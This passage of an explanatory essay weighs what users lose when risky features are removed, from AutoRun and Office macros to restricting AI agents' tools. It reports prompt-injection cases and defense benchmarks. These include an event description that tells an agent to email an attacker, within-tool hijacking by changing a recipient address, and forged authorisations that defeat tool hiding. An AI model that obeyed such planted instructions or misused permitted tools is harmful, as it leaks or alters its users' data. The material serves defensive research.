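| Vista Service Pack 2 | Offered the update | Down 82% |
| XP Service Pack 2 | No longer supported | Little change |
| Windows 7 | Already had the change | Little change |

If AutoRun malware had been declining anyway, infections should have fallen on the unsupported version of XP too. The comparison is rough because people who run unsupported software differ from other users in many ways, but it makes the update the most likely explanation for the drop.

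The figures still have two weaknesses. They count infections by malware that can use AutoRun, but Shostack admitted that Microsoft didn't know how many of those infections came through AutoRun. Some XP users also may not have installed the update, which might explain why XP improved less than Vista. Sean (2011), in *News of AutoRun's Death Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a post from F-Secure's laboratory, found the update listed as optional on an XP test machine.

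Attempts to infect already protected computers also fell, according to l33tdawg. Infected computers spread malware, so turning the feature off on one machine also protected others.

AutoRun malware did not disappear after the update. In its report on the first half of 2011, Microsoft still attributed more than a third of malware to AutoRun abuse, and 45% to methods that require user action, such as tricking people into opening a file. Graham Cluley's *USB Autorun malware on the wane* points out that some of these programs could also spread in other ways. IT Business Edge's *Old malware problem resurfaces* describes a later surge, even though Windows 7 and 8 would not start the malware automatically. These sources don't measure how many attackers changed methods because of the update.

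### Office macros from the internet

It is easier to see how attackers adapt with Office macros, which are small programs inside Word or Excel files. Companies use macros to automate reports, and criminals have long used them to install malware. In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros by default in files from the internet. Microsoft had not published infection rates comparable to those for AutoRun, so the best figures come from Proofpoint, an email security company that counts the methods attackers use.

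Information Security Buzz reports Proofpoint's results for October 2021 to June 2022:

- Attackers' use of macros fell by about 66%.
- Their use of ISO files, which contain a copy of a whole disk, rose by more than 150%.
- Their use of LNK files, which are Windows shortcuts, rose by 1,675%.

ISO files and LNK files (Windows shortcuts) can get around the macro block and start a program. Some of the best-known malware distributors, including the criminals behind Emotet, switched to these files. Adobe had put Windows shortcuts on its denylist for PDF attachments, but that list doesn't affect a shortcut that arrives by email.

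Attackers may have made up for the loss of macros less completely than the figures suggest. A 1,675% rise is nearly an 18-fold increase, but the total could still be small if few attackers used shortcuts before. Proofpoint also counted attempts rather than infections. The period began four months before Microsoft's announcement, so the block can't explain the whole decline. Some criminals may have been preparing for a change they expected, or following others who had found a better method.

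Switching methods was also difficult for the attackers. Proofpoint (2023) found that Emotet's operators sent over 25 million messages in 2022, more than twice as many as the next most active group, but were active only intermittently and slow to adapt to working without macros. This fits Arkin's argument about attackers' costs.

Attackers later moved further away from attachments. BetaNews' *Malicious URLs overtake attachments as top email threat* reports that they increasingly prefer links, which are easier to disguise, and that most want passwords rather than a way to install malware. Some of the links are inside PDFs. Proofpoint's *Social engineering meets sophisticated URLs in today's most dangerous phishing threats* also lists QR codes, fake CAPTCHA pages and text messages among current methods. The macro block can't be the only cause of this shift, since passwords have become more valuable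 as companies have moved their files online.

Attackers tend to end up using features that are too useful for vendors to remove. In the 2021 sample, web links were 88 times as common as launch actions. Even the careful developers of Safari and Edge kept links that users click.

### Restricting an AI agent's tools

Researchers can measure what users lose when a capability is removed more directly with AI agents, because they can run the same tasks with and without a restriction. Many use AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks involving email, calendars, banking and similar tools. Its attacks are prompt injections in the material the agent reads.

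Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls*, describes a system in which a model reads each request before the agent sees any outside content and lists the tools the job should need. Ordinary code then blocks every other tool. In one task, the user asks for the names and email addresses of the other people coming to an event. The event's description contains an instruction to email an attacker. The list for this task contains only calendar and contact lookups, so the code blocks the email.

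The table shows results for 76 tasks that Shavit kept separate from development. The agent used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| Restriction | Successful attacks | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 67.1% completed |
| Classifier that looks for injected text | 7.9% | 42.1% completed |
| Tool filter | 6.5% | 69.7% completed |
| Allowlist of tools | 9.6% | 16.2% blocked |
| Allowlist with limits on inputs; lookups of the user's own data always allowed | 4.3% | 8.8% blocked |
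| Allowlist with limits on inputs and on the order of steps | 2.0% | 31.1% blocked |

The tool filter, which removes tools a job doesn't need, stopped about the same share of attacks as the classifier, which tries to recognise them. But the classifier prevented the agent from finishing many ordinary tasks, while the filter interfered much less with the user's work.

The tool filter did not reduce task completion, while Shavit's allowlist blocked 16.2% of tasks, even though both choose tools from the user's request. Much of the difference probably comes from how they were tested. With the filter, the agent ran with fewer tools and could find another way to finish. Shavit tested the allowlist on records of old runs, so any task that had used a blocked tool counted as blocked. This method also overstates security, because a hijacked agent might find a way around the blocked tool too.

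Restricting some tools took much less away from users than restricting others. Letting the agent freely look up the user's own messages and files did not increase the share of attacks that reached a harmful step. When Shavit let the strictest version freely open web pages, that share rose by 3.7 percentage points, because of the same leak through web addresses that Lockdown Mode prevents.

The 8.8% also excludes roughly another 17% of tasks, in which the system flagged a call without blocking it and someone would have to review it. Shavit gave the flagged calls to a second model, which approved a quarter of the harmless ones and none of the harmful ones.

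Any restriction looks more valuable when tested on an old model. When Shavit tried 20 attacks on an agent using GPT-5.2, none succeeded even without protection, so the allowlist had nothing to improve. But *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, published in March 2026, used different tools and attacks and reports attack success rates above 90% against GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash in one type of agent. The models differ, but such different results also suggest that 20 attempts with one well-known attack are too few to justify dropping the restrictions.

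### Finer rules and longer tasks

Several groups have tried to keep agents useful by restricting individual calls rather than whole tools. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) puts a gate between the agent and its tools. The gate can check where a sensitive value came from, so the agent may pay a bill for the user but may not send money to a recipient named only in a stranger's text. With GPT-5.4, no attack succeeded on either of two benchmarks. Across the models tested, the agents' success rate on the user's own tasks during attacks stayed within 4.18 percentage points of the rate without the gate.

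This is an excellent result, but the researchers wrote the rules themselves after seeing which tools each benchmark used. A company would have to write rules for its own tools and keep them up to date. The gate can't correct a rule that marks the wrong source as trusted.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) restricts combinations of actions. An agent may read a confidential document or email an outsider, but not both in the same session, which keeps two of Willison's three ingredients apart. Muruaga tested this by inserting the attacker's tool call directly, as if the model had already followed the attacker's instructions. Data exfiltration fell from 75–100% to 0% in all four areas of AgentDojo. Task completion fell by 8.6 percentage points in one configuration and 13.9 in another.

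The loss can be larger on long office tasks. *APPA* (2026) tested agents on simulated company work, some with many steps. With protection off, the agents completed 90.0–92.5% of tasks, but 30.0–39.5% of attacks succeeded. With APPA's rules on, they completed 69.2–76.7% of tasks without a successful attack. They completed only 35.8–45.0% under a competing set of rules, so the design of a restriction can matter as much as the decision to restrict. APPA tells a blocked agent how to continue, which probably explains part of its higher completion rate.

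Long tasks are hard to restrict in advance because the agent often learns what it needs along the way. An agent might learn from an email that the figures are in a different folder, and it can't finish if it is limited to the original one. *ATrust* (2026) therefore widens the agent's limits during the task as it finds information the task requires. On a benchmark of longer tasks, agents under attack completed 4.63 to 38.11 percentage points more of their work with this method than with no protection. Some other defenses stopped more attacks, but agents using them often completed much less of their work.

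### What attackers can do with the remaining tools

Criminals who attacked Office users took months to replace macros, but a hijacked agent can look for another tool within the same session. In the tool filter test, the agent was able to finish its work with fewer tools. That ability also helps an attacker, as in the demonstration against Antigravity.

An attacker can also misuse a tool that the task needs. *ToolFence* (2026) calls this within-tool hijacking. If the user asks an agent to email a report to a colleague, an allowlist has to permit email, and an injected instruction may only need to change the address. This is similar to a criminal switching from macros to malicious links in ordinary emails.

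In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) describe a method that hides risky tools until the task requires them and a trusted source has authorised their use. The method stops attacks on hidden tools, but they acknowledge that it does not prevent misuse of a tool after legitimate authorisation, or harmful inputs to a permitted one. The protection also collapsed when the attacker's text could forge the authorisation.

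Attackers who can't steal data may also try to alter it, for example by getting an agent to change a number in a company's accounts instead of sending them to an outsider. In Muruaga's test, the rules that eliminated data exfiltration did not completely stop attackers from manipulating data. A further check, on whether each action was relevant to the user's task, reduced successful manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%.

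### What usage data can tell a vendor

Vendors of AI tools could easily count how often people use a feature, since many of the products run on the vendors' servers, but they publish very little of this data. As with Lockdown Mode, there are no obvious public figures on how many Copilot Chat answers contained images before GitHub disabled them, or how many Copilot diagrams contained links.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls by Anthropic customers' agents. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Of all the calls, about 80% came from agents that seemed to have some safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic could not see everything its customers had built around the model.

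Blocking irreversible actions would disrupt more jobs than the 0.8% figure suggests, because a job usually involves many tool calls. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a job with 50 calls would have about a one in three chance of containing at least one. But they aren't spread evenly, and an agent that answers customers' emails may need one in every job. Blocking them would make such an agent useless, even though it would stop few calls overall.

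The same problem affects the PDF figures. Someone who opens 500 documents like those in the sample would encounter about one launch action, while an engineer in the imaginary factory might use one every day. The average can be the same whether everyone uses a feature once a year or a few people depend on it. When deciding whether to remove a feature, it is more useful to know what share of users need it regularly and whether they have a substitute.

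Frequent use may also reflect bad design. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that 62% of Claude Code users had switched off permission checks at some point or told the product not to ask again about commands. This shows how much people dislike approval prompts, but it doesn't show that they need unrestricted access. Many were probably content with auto mode, which still blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company.

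### Who bears the cost

Occasional users usually lose the least when a risky feature is removed. Someone who opens a few bills a month can do without launch actions, and Müller suggested a browser's viewer as a safer choice for a suspicious PDF. They also gain a lot from a safe default.

Specialists lose more than other users do. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they were still supervising it. Requiring approval for each step would slow down these users in particular. Security professionals and biologists had a similar experience with Fable's safeguards.

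Anthropic also reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for review. The figure roughly indicates how much approving each step slows programmers down, but it's probably too high. Teams that adopt a new mode early may be more productive anyway, and more code changes don't necessarily mean more useful software.

Removing a feature creates work for administrators, who have to find out which teams rely on it, write exceptions and answer complaints. The agent systems with the best results, such as Suresh and Gao's, need the most detailed rules, so they shift some of the burden from users to the people who configure the product. A small company may have nobody to do this work.

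Removing a feature also affects businesses that build products around it. When Microsoft restricted AutoRun, makers of USB drives could no longer rely on their software starting by itself. According to Shostack, partners raised concerns, and companies that needed the function added U3, a technology that lets part of a USB drive appear to Windows as a CD. They had 22 months between the announcement of the change and its wide release. Microsoft also offered a tool that reversed the change for customers who preferred the old behaviour.

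There seems to be no good evidence on how restricting agents affects people with disabilities, though they may well lose more than others. None of the agent experiments measured it. Someone who can't easily use a mouse or read a screen might rely on an agent to fill in a form that another person could complete by hand. If the vendor turns the agent off, doing the task manually is a poor substitute for that user. A vendor could measure the effect by including people with disabilities in its tests before it changes the default.
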